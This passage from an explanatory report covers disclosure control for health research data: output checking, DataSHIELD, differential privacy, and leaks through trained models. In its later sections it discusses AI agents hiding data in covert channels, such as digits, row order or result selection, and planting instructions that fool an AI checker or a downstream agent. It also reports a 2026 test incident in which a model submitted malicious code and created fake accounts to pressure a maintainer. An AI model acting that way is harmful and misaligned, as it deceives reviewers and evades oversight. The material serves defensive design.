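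Caixin reported that the platform was still closed in mid-November. The University of Manchester has arranged a meeting for 16 December, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, where researchers can ask about the staged reopening and what they will be able to take off the platform.

*Trust without safeguards*, a May 2026 article in the BMJ, criticises UK Biobank for leaving individual researchers responsible for confidentiality. It argues that researchers are not experts in disclosure, so a mature service separates access to data from the release of results and has someone independent review every output. The planned engine would separate access from release if researchers could not influence its tests. It is less clear whether software can count as an independent reviewer, especially for outputs that need judgement. A confidence level can help decide which files a person should open, but a disguised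 file could score well because someone designed it to look ordinary.

### Language models as checkers

SACRO's tests are fixed rules that a person can read, and the SACRO statement does not count them as AI. Its signatories accept that later systems may use AI and ask developers to consider public concerns about it, including biased data.

A language model could help with work that fixed rules do badly. It could compare a researcher's explanation with the code and identify a zero count of 16-year-olds with degrees as unsurprising. It could also detect when two tables describe almost the same people, which ACRO can't do. Most of these are repeat cases, where staff time is scarcest.

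But there are reasons to be cautious about letting a model release anything. The agents in Taraz and colleagues' simulated office missed indirect identification when they checked their own messages. A separate model might make the same mistake about a patient with a rare combination of characteristics. The checker also has to read the output, so an instruction hidden there could influence it as well. If the agent and the checker use the same model, text that fools one is more likely to fool the other.

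One sensible arrangement is to let the model refer an output to a person even if it passed the fixed tests, but not release one that failed them. An attacker who fooled the model could then get an output released only if it had also passed the fixed tests. The operator would still have to watch for unnecessary referrals, because each one takes up a person's time.

### Ten thousand outputs a day

Suppose a hospital group's agents produce 10,000 outputs a day, and a person needs three minutes to check one. The daily work is:

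hours = outputs × share left for people × 3 ÷ 60

| Cleared automatically | Outputs left for people | Hours a day | Checkers needed, at seven hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 500 | About 71 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 50 | About 7 |
| 99% | 100 | 5 | Less than 1 |

Having a person see every output would therefore require about 71 checkers, or twice as many if two people checked each one. Few hospitals would pay for that. An operator that wants this many outputs has to let software release most of them without human review, which the SACRO process does not allow.

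Even the 50 hours in the middle row is probably too low. The software would clear the easy outputs, so the 1,000 left for people would be harder than average. At 15 minutes each, they would take 250 hours and need about 36 checkers.

Clearing 99% automatically would be harder still. If Alves and Ritchie's shares applied to agents' outputs, runners would make up at most 90%, and strangers alone could take up the 1% left for people to check. Software would then have to decide almost every repeater, although repeaters are by definition the outputs that need a person's judgement.

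The operator could instead have the software refuse repeaters automatically, much as the Norwegian system does by not producing them. A refusal would delay an agent less than a researcher, because the agent can merge two age groups and try again within seconds, and its user may never notice. The software would also block some useful results, such as a small cluster of infections on one ward, so hospital staff would need another way to see those.

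Automatic refusals also help an attacker. Someone who can try thousands of versions of a question will learn which ones pass. A refusal can itself disclose information, because if the only possible reason is a count below ten, the user learns that the count is below ten. The operator therefore has to limit repeated attempts and avoid giving precise reasons for refusals.

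## Restricting what analysis code can return

An operator can limit what an analyst's code can return instead of inspecting whatever it produces. This requires a trusted layer, which is software that receives the code's results and releases only certain kinds. The analyst must not be able to alter this layer. ACRO does not meet this condition, because its tests run in the analyst's session, where other code could replace them.

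### Filtering commands and results

LISSY, the Luxembourg service for income and wealth data, gives researchers a good deal of freedom. They submit programs written in R, SAS, SPSS or Stata and usually get results within a couple of minutes. LIS, the organisation that runs the service, checks each job automatically before and after it runs. The first check flags commands that print individual records, such as "list" in Stata, and commands that browse or delete files. It also flags frequency tables of continuous variables, because a table of exact incomes has almost one row per household. After the job runs, the system holds very long results for a person to review. sdcTools mentions RADL, from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, as a similar system.

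The researcher gets only plain text back and can't look at a strange value to find out what went wrong. LIS provides small sample files for debugging, but researchers can't draw conclusions from them. Anyone who tries to view individual records may lose access.

These filters work best against careless code. A list of forbidden commands covers only the ones somebody has thought of, and R and Stata have many ways to display a number. A limit on output length blocks a printout of 10,000 households but not one household's income. A regression with a variable that singles out one patient can reveal that patient's data, but it passes both filters because it uses ordinary commands and produces a short result.

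OpenSAFELY relies more on openness and its two human checkers. Researchers write their code using dummy data, invented records with the same layout as the real ones. The platform then runs the code on the real records and lists the run in a public log.

Dummy data rarely contain the faults of real data, such as a discharge date earlier than the admission date, so code that worked in testing may fail or give a wrong answer. The public log may deter a researcher who has a reputation to lose, and it lets outsiders ask questions. But it can't stop a leak, and it is useful only if somebody reads it.

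### Approved functions only

DataSHIELD is stricter, because researchers can't run ordinary R commands on the records. It lets them analyse records from several institutions without moving the records (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, *DataSHIELD*, 2025). A researcher calls an approved function, each institution's server runs it on its own records, and the researcher's computer combines the summaries the servers return. In most cases the result is identical to what the researcher would get by pooling the records.

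Some functions create something on the server, such as a new variable, and return only a status message. Others return statistics, but only if those statistics pass tests on the server. By default, every non-empty cell in a table must contain at least three people, and a regression can have at most about a third as many coefficients as people. The data owner sets these limits, and the researcher can see them but can't change them. No function displays the records, and the regression functions leave out residuals and predicted values.

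These restrictions inconvenience analysts. *dsSynthetic*, which introduces a tool for generating artificial data, explains that code is harder to write and debug when the analyst can't see the records. Some standard methods are also incompatible with the restrictions. Cox regression, a popular way to analyse survival, compares each patient who dies with everyone still at risk at that moment. Running it across several hospitals would require the servers to share information about individual patients. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* (Svennblad, Delcoigne and colleagues, 2026) offers a substitute that divides time into intervals and assumes a constant death rate within each. It gives approximately the same estimates, but the software blocks the analysis if any interval at any hospital has too few deaths.

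DataSHIELD can still leak protected data. The minimum count ignores empty cells, so a table can pass even if it reveals that everyone in a group has the same diagnosis. Functions that are safe individually may also reveal protected data when combined. Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, showed on test data that someone could combine permitted functions to reconstruct protected values almost exactly.

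Data owners can respond by switching functions off. DataSHIELD's *Disclosure control*, an archived settings page, lists the default mode as "permissive". The newer default, "banana", blocks eight functions useful in known attacks that infer individual values. It still allows another 14 that someone could use for differencing. A stricter mode blocks those too, but honest researchers need some of them to recode a variable or select a subgroup.

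Svennblad and colleagues acknowledge that DataSHIELD assumes "honest-but-curious" users, who follow the procedure but may look closely at the results they receive. It gives no formal guarantee against malicious users. Avraam and colleagues recommend that a person also check results before publication.

### Table servers that add noise

A table server has users choose variables from a menu instead of submitting code, and it returns a table with small random changes to the counts. If each published count might be wrong by two or three, nobody can subtract one from another and be sure that the groups differ by exactly one person.

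The server shouldn't draw new noise for every request, because a user could ask for the same count 100 times and average the answers, leaving only a tenth of the noise. A common solution is to derive the noise from the records in the cell, so that a count of the same people always gets the same noise. But a user can still get different estimates of a total by adding men to women, or people under 50 to those 50 and over, and then average them to reduce the noise.

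Users cannot run regressions or most other methods, and the numbers of men and women may no longer add up to the published total. The owner also has to decide how much noise to add and how many tables to allow. Differential privacy offers a way to calculate this.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the probability of any output. Roy, Setty and colleagues, in *Airavat*, define it for a computation F as:

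Pr[F(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[F(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must hold for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by a single record, and for every set S of possible outputs. Because the inequality concerns probabilities, the computation has to include some randomness.

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, a patient's record can make any output at most about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as likely. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 1.11 times. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

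The other parameter, δ (delta), allows a small probability of outputs that would be impossible without a particular record. Roy and colleagues give the example of a program that lists the ten most common words in a large collection of text, with some noise in the counts. A very rare word has a tiny chance of making the list if it appears once in the collection and no chance if it doesn't. No multiple of zero satisfies the inequality, so the program needs a nonzero δ. δ must be extremely small, because a system could publish somebody's whole record with probability δ and still meet the definition. For simple counts, δ can be zero.

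The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism:

published answer = true answer + Laplace noise of scale Δ ÷ ε

Here Δ is the sensitivity, the most that adding or removing one record could change the true answer. For a count of patients, Δ is 1, so if ε is 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2. Its standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8, and 95% of published counts will be within 6 of the true count. Noise of this size hardly matters for a count of 400, but it makes a count of 4 almost useless.

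The noise protects individual patients because each increase of one in its size makes it only 1.65 times less likely. Suppose the true count is 400 and the system publishes 404, so the noise was 4. Without one of the patients, the true count would be 399, and the noise would have to be 5 to give the same answer. Noise of 5 is only 1.65 times less likely than noise of 4, so the published figure is weak evidence about whether that patient was counted.

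*Differential Privacy Under Fire*, by Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, compares a count of all hospital patients over 40 with a count of patients named John Doe over 40. Both counts have a sensitivity of 1, so they get the same noise. The noise leaves the first count useful but makes the second meaningless, so nobody has to notice that the second query is suspicious.

For a total, the owner has to cap each person's contribution. If the cap for a hospital stay is 30 days, Δ is 30 and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 85 days. Among 400 patients, noise of that size changes the average stay by about 0.2 days. Among 12 patients, it changes the average by about 7 days, which could be more than the average itself.

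### The privacy budget

Under basic composition, the ε values of successive answers add up, so a hundred counts with an ε of 0.5 each have a total ε of 50. The limit on how much one record could change the probability of the whole set of answers is then a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, which is no practical protection. Keeping the total at 1 would limit each count to an ε of 0.01 and give its noise a standard deviation of about 141.

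Questions about separate groups use less of the privacy budget than questions about overlapping groups. If each patient is on only one ward, counting the patients on every ward separately uses the same amount of the budget as one count.

A system with a privacy budget only has to add each request's privacy loss to a running total and refuse the request if the total would be too high. This replaces the impossible task of searching for differencing attacks. The guarantee holds whatever readers already know and whatever they later do with the answers, so nobody has to guess at either.

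Differential privacy doesn't prevent every kind of disclosure. If all 40 patients on a ward have the same infection, a noisy count will still show that nearly all of them have it. *Privacy Integrated Queries* (McSherry, 2010) explains that differential privacy does not promise to prevent harm, only that a person's presence in the data will not cause it. A reader would have reached the same conclusion about any one patient from the other 39 records.

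### Running untrusted code under this guarantee

PINQ, Airavat and GUPT are research systems that apply differential privacy to programs written by outsiders.

| System | What the analyst supplies | What the data owner has to trust | How the system limits the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINQ | A program that queries the records | PINQ and the software that runs it | Returns only noisy statistics, within a budget |
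| Airavat | Code that processes one record at a time | Airavat, the operating system and the cloud provider | Cuts off files and the network, and limits each record's contribution |
| GUPT | An existing program with a numerical result | GUPT and the service that hosts it | Runs the program on separate blocks of records in isolated chambers |

McSherry's PINQ lets an analyst write an ordinary C# program, but the program can get information from the records only as noisy statistics. The analyst chooses an ε for each statistic. PINQ subtracts the resulting privacy loss from a budget set by the data owner, and refuses the query if too little remains.

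The analyst can filter or group the records first. PINQ calculates how many records in the result could change because of one original record, then multiplies the privacy budget the query uses by that number. With this rule, an agent would gain nothing by copying a patient's row 20 times, which was enough to get past ACRO. One patient could affect 20 rows, so the query would use 20 times as much of the budget.

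Airavat uses MapReduce, a common way of processing large datasets in two stages. The analyst writes the code for the first stage, which turns each record into numbers. Trusted code then combines the numbers and adds noise. In Roy and colleagues' example, Bob analyses a shop's sales and declares that each customer will add between 0 and 25 orders to the total. Suppose his code secretly produces 1,000 if Alice is a customer. Airavat replaces the 1,000 with a value in that range, such as 12.5, and adds enough noise to hide a difference of 25. Bob's total becomes less accurate, but he learns very little about Alice. Airavat doesn't report that a number was out of range, because that would reveal to Bob that Alice is a customer.

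Bob's code can't write files, use the network or carry information from one record to the next. It also can't return text of its own, because a malicious program could hide a record in a product name. Bob can ask how many iPods and pens the shop sold, because he names those products in advance, but he can't ask for a list of everything it sold. Under this rule, a hospital's AI agent couldn't return its page of explanation.

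*GUPT*, by Mohan, Thakurta and colleagues, describes a system for running existing programs without changing them. The system divides the records into blocks, runs the program separately on each, limits every answer to a set range, averages the answers, and adds noise to the average before publishing it. With 10,000 patients, the standard formula gives about 40 blocks of 250. Each patient can affect only one block, so if the answers must lie between 0 and 30 days, one patient can move the average by at most 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75 days.

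This flexibility makes the results less accurate. With ε at 0.5, the noise in GUPT's average would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 days. If the number of patients is already public, adding noise directly to the total instead would reduce this to about 12 minutes. Mohan and colleagues reduce the gap by choosing better block sizes. A program may also give different results on 250 patients than on 10,000, particularly if it studies a rare disease.

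These guarantees do not depend on the analyst's intentions. The systems add enough noise to cover the largest effect that one record could have on the answer, whether the code is correct, faulty or malicious. An operator can therefore use these systems without knowing whether a planted instruction has influenced an agent.

### What the noise does not cover

The mathematics protects the answer, but an analyst may also learn something through a side channel, such as how long the program ran or whether the system accepted it. Haeberlen and colleagues found side channels in both PINQ and Airavat, whose designers knew about the problem and had partly addressed it. Even one leaked bit breaks the guarantee if it answers a yes-or-no question about a patient.

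Haeberlen and colleagues built a system called Fuzz to close the channels that a remote user could exploit. It calculates a query's privacy loss without looking at the records. It also allows a fixed amount of time to process each record and substitutes a default answer if the code overruns. This makes queries slower. Airavat makes precise timing harder, but Roy and colleagues accept that no computer can close every timing channel. Mohan and colleagues say that GUPT resists all known classes of attack.

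The noise can also be faulty. Computers can represent only some numbers exactly, so certain published values may be possible with one true answer and impossible with another. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) describes this as one of several problems that the theory does not cover. An operator who writes a simple noise generator from the textbook formula may therefore get much weaker protection than the formula should provide.

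### Objections to differential privacy

Researchers mostly object to the loss of accuracy. In one of Roy and colleagues' experiments, Airavat processed a week of AOL searches and could release fewer than 1% of about 109,000 distinct queries, because people had typed most of them only a few times. Other tasks lost less accuracy. For example, a program that classified documents was 95% accurate once ε was above about 0.6.

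Supporters can reply that the noise distorts small counts most, and a research data centre would often refuse to release those anyway. But a checker who is persuaded by the researcher's argument can make an exception and release an exact count of two. With an ε of 0.5, the published count might well be 5 or −1, however good the argument.

The budget also runs out, and in Haeberlen and colleagues' model the owner must then stop answering questions about the dataset forever. Separate budgets for each user would last longer, but users could share their answers. This limit is a serious problem for a national health dataset that thousands of researchers want to use for decades.

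The best reply is that other systems have a limit too, but don't measure it. Roy and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that enough sufficiently accurate answers can reveal a whole dataset, and that the number needed grows only in proportion to the dataset's size. Research data centres have managed without a budget partly because honest researchers don't choose their questions to reconstruct records. An operator whose agent answers questions from the public can't assume the same of the people asking.

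Differential privacy is particularly ill-suited to exploratory work. The economist studying factory closures may run hundreds of regressions before she finds the one she wants, and each would use up some of the budget. She also couldn't look at an outlier to see whether somebody had typed an extra zero. Dummy data would help her debug her code but wouldn't show her which model fits the real factories. GUPT lets analysts state how accurate an answer they need and calculates the ε for them, which makes the budget easier to allocate but doesn't increase it.

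A centre could let an economist explore the exact records, with noise added only to the results she takes away. She would keep much of her freedom, but the guarantee would be weaker because her choice of results would depend on records she had seen without noise. That risk may be acceptable with an economist, but an agent under someone else's influence could use its choice of results to send a message.

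Somebody also has to choose ε. Roy and colleagues say they can't recommend a general value because it depends on the data, the purpose and the threat. Choosing ε is a matter of judgement, much like choosing the popular threshold of ten, although the effect of changing ε is easier to calculate.

### Reviewing the code instead

A centre can also approve a program and then release its results without checking each one. This works best for a program that runs repeatedly, such as a script that a hospital uses every Monday to report the average length of stay on each ward. A reviewer can read the script once instead of checking its results every week. Reading the code may also expose tricks that are invisible in the results, such as copied rows or a variable that equals one for a single patient.

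But safe code can produce an unsafe result when the data change. If a ward has only one patient next Monday, its average length of stay is that patient's length of stay. The reviewer can't see this in the script, so either the script or a trusted layer has to check how many patients are in each group on every run.

Code can also be hard to review. A 50-line script may call packages with many thousands more lines, and the reviewer has to make sure that the version that runs is the one they approved. Roy and colleagues consider it hard to work out how much one record could affect the result of arbitrary code. Their system, Airavat, therefore makes the analyst declare a range for the code's outputs and enforces it, so the data owner doesn't have to read the code. Review is even less practical for an agent that writes a new program for almost every question, because an approval could rarely be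 reused.

A trusted layer still needs careful review, but experts can review it once for everybody. The PINQ prototype was only 613 lines long. DataSHIELD is harder to review because its community has contributed more than 20 packages. Avraam and colleagues say that trusting every developer to have considered disclosure is a major challenge for data owners. DataSHIELD keeps a permanent log of commands, which can help expose an attack that takes several steps. But if a single function leaks a record, the log will look like ordinary analysis, so somebody has to find the fault in the function itself.

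## Outputs a reader cannot check by eye

A checker can read a table of 20 numbers and question any of them. A trained model may contain millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, yet it can reveal who was in its training data. A hidden payload is just as hard to find by reading.

### What a trained model keeps

A trained model makes predictions using numbers, called parameters, that a computer has adjusted to fit a set of records. Suppose a researcher wants to predict which patients will stay in hospital for more than two weeks. Inside a research data centre, she trains a model on the records of 10,000 past patients, then asks to take the model out so that hospitals can use it.

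According to *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021), the saved file contains the model's parameters, usually describes the model's structure and settings, and may include the names of the variables. With some methods, it also contains patients' records.

One such method, k-nearest neighbours, makes a prediction for a new patient by finding the most similar past patients, so the model file has to include all the past patients' records. A support vector machine, which separates patients into groups, keeps only some of the records, usually those near the boundary between groups. A researcher could easily export either kind of model without realising that it contains patient records. Even an ordinary regression can cause the problem, because R's standard "glm" function stores the training data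 in the saved model by default. A researcher could therefore take away the whole dataset along with a few coefficients that would be safe to print.

A decision tree sorts patients into small groups, called leaves, based on their characteristics. A leaf with one patient is like a table cell with a count of one, and the default settings of a popular Python library allow it. A checker could go through the leaves of one tree by hand. But a random forest combines many trees, and a patient who shares a leaf with others in every tree may still be the only one in a particular combination of leaves.

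A neural network can memorise training records in its parameters, even though it doesn't store them as rows. This is more likely with overfitting, where a model matches its training data so closely that it does worse on new cases. But Jefferson and colleagues cite research that recovered training text from GPT-2, an early language model, and found that such models can memorise sensitive data even without overfitting.

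### Membership and attribute inference

People outside the data centre can attack a model in two main ways. In membership inference, they try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In attribute inference, they use what they already know to try to work out something unknown about a person.

Membership inference works because models are often more confident about records they were trained on. If the hospital model makes a prediction with 97% confidence for one patient and about 80% for similar patients, the first patient's record was probably in the training data. An attacker can train imitation models on other data to learn what this difference usually looks like.

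Learning that someone is in the training data may reveal very little if the data cover everyone in a city. But if they cover only people with a stigmatising illness, membership reveals the diagnosis. GRAIMATTER's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), a summary of an eight-month British project, treats membership as the more important risk partly because an attacker who knows that someone is in the data can then look for other facts about them.

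The project gives an imaginary example of attribute inference. An attacker knows from public sources that a Member of Parliament is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma. The attacker then puts many questions to a model trained at the local hospital and learns that the MP is probably overweight and has slightly high blood pressure.

It is hard to tell whether this is a leak. A useful medical model should be able to predict that a 62-year-old smoker with diabetes has high blood pressure, even if it has never seen that person's record. The test therefore has to measure whether the model reveals more about people in its training data than about everyone else. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, do this with a ratio:

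attribute risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly ÷ share of other records guessed correctly

Suppose a simulated attacker can work out blood pressure for 30% of the patients in the training data and 20% of other patients. The ratio of the two shares is 1.5, so the model is leaking information about the people it was trained on. If both shares were 30%, the ratio would be 1, and the attacker would have learned only a general pattern. A numerical guess counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true value.

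A ratio of 1 does not rule out class disclosure. If a model predicts that all men in their late forties at one clinic use cocaine, the prediction may be just as accurate for men outside the training data as for men in it. The prediction still reveals something about every man in the group, and no test that compares members with non-members can detect this.

### Testing a model before release

Smith and colleagues built SACRO-ML, a package that does for trained models roughly what ACRO does for tables. One part, SafeModel, wraps the usual training commands. It warns researchers about risky settings, such as those that allow a decision-tree leaf to contain a single patient, and reads its limits from a file that only the data centre can edit. It also detects when someone trains a model with unsafe settings and then switches to safe ones without retraining. When the researcher requests release,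 SafeModel writes a report for the checker.

The other part attacks the finished model. One test uses a published method of membership inference. Another gives the simulated attacker information that no outsider should have, namely which records were in the training data and which weren't. It then measures how well the attacker can use the model's predictions to tell the two groups apart. Smith and colleagues included this worst case because a data centre can't recall a released model when somebody invents a better attack.

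They describe the result as an upper limit on the risk. That is reasonable for attacks that use the model's predictions, but someone who has the file can also inspect the parameters. On the other hand, a real attacker would know much less than the test assumes, so a model that fails it might be safe in practice.

An average score can hide the people most at risk. Suppose an attacker guesses whether each of 10,000 people was in the training data, and half of them were. The attacker is certain, and right, about ten people and tosses a coin for the rest. The expected score is:

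(10 + 9,990 ÷ 2) ÷ 10,000 = 50.05%

On average, this attack looks no better than chance, yet ten people have lost their privacy. A checker would never approve a table just because most of its cells were safe, and models should be held to the same standard. In their own experiments, GRAIMATTER's researchers found models that looked safe on average but were clearly vulnerable when they examined the most confident predictions. They recommend checking how many members of the training data an attacker can identify while wrongly identifying very few non-members.

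The project also recommends simpler checks. Staff should withhold some records from the researcher, because they need records that were not used to train the model to run the attacks. They can use the same records to check whether the model performs as well as the researcher says, since a large drop in performance suggests overfitting. They should also read the training code, accept only file types they can open and inspect, and compare the size of the model with the size of the data.

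These checks need more skill than most output checking. Jefferson and colleagues interviewed staff at 14 British and six international centres and found that none of them had a mature process for checking models. GRAIMATTER later produced usable tests but no universal pass mark, because a safe score depends on the data and the type of model. It expected models to cost more to check than ordinary results for the foreseeable future.

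There was little evidence of actual harm to weigh against this burden. The project's 2022 literature search found no data breach caused by a trained model, although few people had trained models on health records by then. Successful membership attacks are also hard to notice, because the attacker only has to use the model in the normal way.

### Releasing the model or only its answers

A data centre can keep the model on its own server and let people send it queries, which GRAIMATTER calls query control. Nobody outside can examine the parameters, and the server can limit the number of queries or refuse a long series of nearly identical ones. Hospitals get their predictions, but they depend on the server, and other scientists can't inspect the model to see how it works.

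Researchers can also train a model with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the effect of any one record. The project warns that researchers can undo this protection by training, for example, 50 noisy models and choosing the one most like a model trained without noise. Data centre staff should therefore choose the random starting number that determines the noise.

The more recent *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) tries to make these choices routine. It sorts models by what they produce instead of how they learn, much as the "statbarns" sort statistics. For models that store records, it suggests either anonymising the training data or allowing only controlled queries by trusted users. For many other models, staff can estimate the risk only by simulating attacks.

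*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers projects from design to release. Its framework has 28 statements, each with a responsible person and a priority of "must", "should" or "could". It also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. This should save effort, because a model that predicts hospital bed numbers doesn't need the same scrutiny as one trained on HIV patients' data. Because the framework starts at the design stage, a researcher can find out that her method stores records in time to choose another. If she finds out only at the airlock, she may have to throw away months of work.

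British centres have very different policies. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes how a data centre in Dundee has a technical expert attack each model with full access to its parameters, though the centre may still refuse to release it. Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026) has checkers use SACRO-ML's results to decide whether to release a model, send it back for changes or refuse it. DARE UK's *VISTA* reports that a 14-month trial involving the same centre "safely trained and exported outputs from AI and machine learning models", which may mean predictions and not the models themselves.

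Under its May 2026 policy, the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) does not let researchers bring a trained or partly trained AI model into its centre, or take any AI model out, "under any circumstances". They may use AI methods inside the centre if they have ethical approval and the method is safe. UK LLC expects to relax the rule on bringing models in and says it will follow developing practice elsewhere. Its example is a group that worked on assessing AI risks, but DARE UK's *AI Risk Evaluation Community Group* page now lists that group as archived.

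UK LLC's policy prevents others from reusing researchers' models or fully reproducing their results. But it is a sensible default for a centre without an expert who can interpret an attack report, because the centre can still release a safe model it first refused but can't get an unsafe one back after release.

The policy would also exclude almost any AI agent, because agents run on pre-trained models. A hospital that does use an agent can avoid some of these problems by having it look up records as needed instead of training it on them. Training could store patients' details in the agent's parameters. Those details could then appear in any later answer, and the log of opened records would not show where the details came from.

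### The confinement problem

Records can end up in a model by accident, but someone could also put them there deliberately. Jefferson and colleagues point out that data centres wrote their guidelines for tables and graphs, which have little room for hidden data. A model file may be large and unreadable, so it can hide much more.

Computer scientists have studied the general problem for more than 50 years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asks how to stop a program from leaking the information it works with. He imagines a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program. The customer wants the program's answer but doesn't want its owner to learn the data.

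Blocking the program's access to files and messages doesn't stop it from leaking information. Its owner has to receive a bill for the work, and the program could encode information in that bill. The program could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program could detect the changes.

Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel, because it is supposed to reach the owner. He calls the changes in workload a covert channel, a route that nobody intended for communication. People now often use "covert channel" more loosely for any hidden route. Lampson thought a defender had to list and block every channel, but doubted that anyone could rigorously find them all even in a moderately complex system. He proposed that the customer should decide what goes into the channels that have to stay open.

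An agent's table is like the bill. The hospital can't block the table, because that is what it wants from the agent. But the hospital can decide what a table may contain and leave the agent as few choices as possible.

### How much room an output has

A defender can calculate the most information that an output could hide without knowing how anyone would hide it. Suppose a regression has 100 coefficients, and the software prints each one with five more digits than anybody needs, such as 0.41372856 instead of 0.414. Each spare digit can take ten values, so it has room for log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The total is:

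100 coefficients × 5 digits × 3.32 = about 1,660 bits, or 208 bytes

The last digits of the coefficients can hold about 200 letters, enough for a patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis. A checker could not spot this hidden text by looking at the digits, because the last digits of a genuine coefficient look random too.

Rounding to 0.414 removes all of this room and loses almost nothing useful. If the coefficient has a standard error of 0.02, even the third decimal place carries very little information about the true value. Rounding mainly affects someone who wants to check that they have reproduced the calculation exactly, and they could do that inside the data centre.

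Rounding doesn't guarantee that the remaining digits are genuine, because an agent that fills in the table itself can enter any numbers. A trusted program should therefore calculate the coefficients from the records and round them before the agent can touch the result.

Even then, the order of a table's rows can carry information. A table with 20 rows can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, enough to encode 61 bits, or just under 8 bytes. The hospital can prevent this by always sorting rows alphabetically. The choice of which results to report is harder to remove. An agent that selects ten results from 20 has 184,756 possible combinations, enough to encode about 17 bits. The hospital could require all 20 or choose the ten itself, but an agent that can't make such choices is of little use as an analyst.

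One bit is enough to reveal whether a particular person has HIV, so 17 bits matter even though they are tiny compared with a patient's file. And if a hospital group's agents produced 10,000 outputs a day with 17 bits of choice in each, the total would be about 21,000 bytes a day, as much as 100 of the unrounded regressions.

These figures are upper limits, and using any of that capacity would require someone outside who knew how to read the message. Data centres have had little reason to calculate them, because a researcher can memorise a diagnosis however the outputs are rounded. An agent's outputs may be its only way to get information out, so limiting how much they can carry achieves much more with an agent than with a person.

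A trained model can hold far more data than a table. A fairly small model with a million parameters, stored at the common 32 bits each, takes up 4 million bytes, as much as 10,000 patient records of 400 characters each. GRAIMATTER's size check should flag such a model, because the project expects most models to be far smaller than their training data. But it exempts some large neural networks, which can hold the most data.

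Storing the model's parameters less precisely would leave less room to hide data in them, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. Staff can also rerun the training code. If they get the same parameters, nobody edited the file after training. They still have to read the code, in case it copies records into the model during training.

### Leaving less room

Several simple defences work without detecting anything. They remove whatever the reader doesn't need, whether or not it is hiding something.

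| Defence | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Extra fields and free choice of layout | The values in the permitted fields |
| Rounding | Spare digits | The digits that readers need |
| Rebuilding the file | Everything except the values | False values, and any text that is copied across |
| Size limit | Bulk copies of records | Small leaks, such as one patient's record |
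| Plain text instead of active files | Macros and scripts that run when someone opens the file | Words that influence a person or an AI system |

To rebuild a file, a trusted program reads the values it expects from the agent's file, checks each one and writes them into a new file. Suppose the hospital's agent produces a spreadsheet of average stays on 12 wards. The program looks for 12 ward names from the hospital's own list and 12 numbers between 0 and 365. It rounds the numbers, sorts the wards and creates a new spreadsheet, leaving the original inside the secure environment. The new spreadsheet leaves out comments, formulas and details of the original file's history, without anyone having to look for them.

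The same method works for charts. The agent supplies the points, the points go through the usual disclosure tests, and the trusted program draws the chart. This also avoids the problem that some image formats store exact values even when the graph appears to show rounded ones.

The rebuilding program can only recreate the kinds of output its designers planned for, so an unusual chart or a new kind of table will not get through until somebody extends the program. This would be a much bigger nuisance for a research data centre whose users invent new outputs every week than for a hospital that wants the same dozen tables. The program also has to open files that may be dangerous, so it should run in isolation, with no access to the records.

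None of this works well for the page of explanation that accompanies the agent's table, because the same paragraph can be written in countless ways and words can't be rounded as numbers can. The hospital could release only standard sentences with approved numbers in them. Or it could release the table alone and show the full explanation only to staff who are already allowed to see the records.

### Outputs that act on their recipient

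The most familiar payloads that act on their recipient are small programs in documents and spreadsheets that run when somebody opens the file. Loading a Python model saved in some common formats can also run code, which a data-only format avoids. HIC checks models for malicious software before they enter its data centre. It also treats a transfer between two projects inside the centre as a request to leave and a request to enter, so a model has to pass both sets of checks.

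An analysis script is riskier because the recipient is supposed to run it. If a hospital analyst runs an agent's script under her own account, the script can do anything she is allowed to do. An output check that looks only for patients' data would approve a malicious script that contained none.

An incident in July 2026 shows that this danger is real. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The Institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

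The Institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model did not attack less often, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. So a model may recognise that an action is harmful and take it anyway. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

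The model had internet access during the test, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent would do something similar while analysing hospital records. It does show that a capable model can write a harmful output and try to get it past the reviewer.

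The maintainer was in much the same position as an output checker. A checker who receives three messages supporting an exception request may take them as evidence that colleagues need the result, but one agent could have written all three. An agent should have only one way to contact the checker, and it shouldn't be able to create accounts.

For scripts, the safest course is to release the results and keep the code inside. If someone outside needs the code, a person should read it first, and the recipient should run it in an isolated environment without confidential files or a network connection.

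Restricting outputs to plain text does not protect against instructions aimed at another AI system, because those instructions can be written in plain text. Suppose a second agent turns the first one's findings into an email to ward managers. The first agent's report might contain an instruction for the second to attach a file or leave out a warning.

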